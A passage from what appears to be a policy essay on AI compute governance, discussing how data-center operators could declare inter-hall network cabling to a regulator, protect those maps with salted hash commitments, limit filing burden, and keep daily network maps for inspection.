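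The security risk is more serious. A single file showing the cabling at every large AI site would be valuable to a spy and could show a saboteur which duct to cut. Baker and colleagues warn that careless verification could expose sensitive information and concentrate power. The simplest protection is to leave detailed maps with the operators and give the regulator only the declarations. But even the declaration for the model campus reveals that one cable connects its two halves, so the regulator would have to keep that page confidential.

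An operator could also divide its map into sections, such as one for each pair of halls, and send the regulator a hash of each section on the date of the declaration. An inspector could later ask to see one section and confirm that it matches its hash. The operator couldn't change the old map after learning which section the inspector wanted. Harack and colleagues describe this as a cryptographic escrow and suggest that countries could use it to reveal sensitive facts gradually.

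The method has two limits. First, if a section contains only a few numbers, a thief could guess them, compute the hash of each guess and look for a match. The operator can prevent this by adding a long, secret random number to the section before computing the hash. The second limit is more basic. A hash proves that the operator hasn't changed the map, but the map could have been false from the beginning, so someone still has to compare it with the cables.

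Cost is a smaller obstacle for a site of this size. The operator's software can list the working links automatically, and an engineer can add the idle ones by hand. Inspections cost more, but checking the 1,208 links between the halls is manageable. The burden could be heavier for a small data center without its own network engineers, so a regulator could require only a chip count and total outside bandwidth from sites far below the threshold.

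Networks also change constantly as equipment fails and technicians replace it. Requiring a new declaration for every change would produce many unimportant filings. Most changes happen inside a hall and don't affect the form. For the rest, the operator could file an update only when the total between two halls changed by more than, say, 10%, or when any change moved the boundary of a cluster. The second condition is necessary because a single fast link can merge two clusters.

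Between updates, the operator could save a discovery map every day and keep the maps for a few years. Existing software can compare one map with the next, so an official could ask for only the differences. The operator would need to keep separate logs of the settings of optical circuit switches and of any software that turns ports on and off. The operator would also have to explain any missing map. Some gaps will have innocent causes, such as a failed server, but a month of missing maps during a large training run would justify an inspection.
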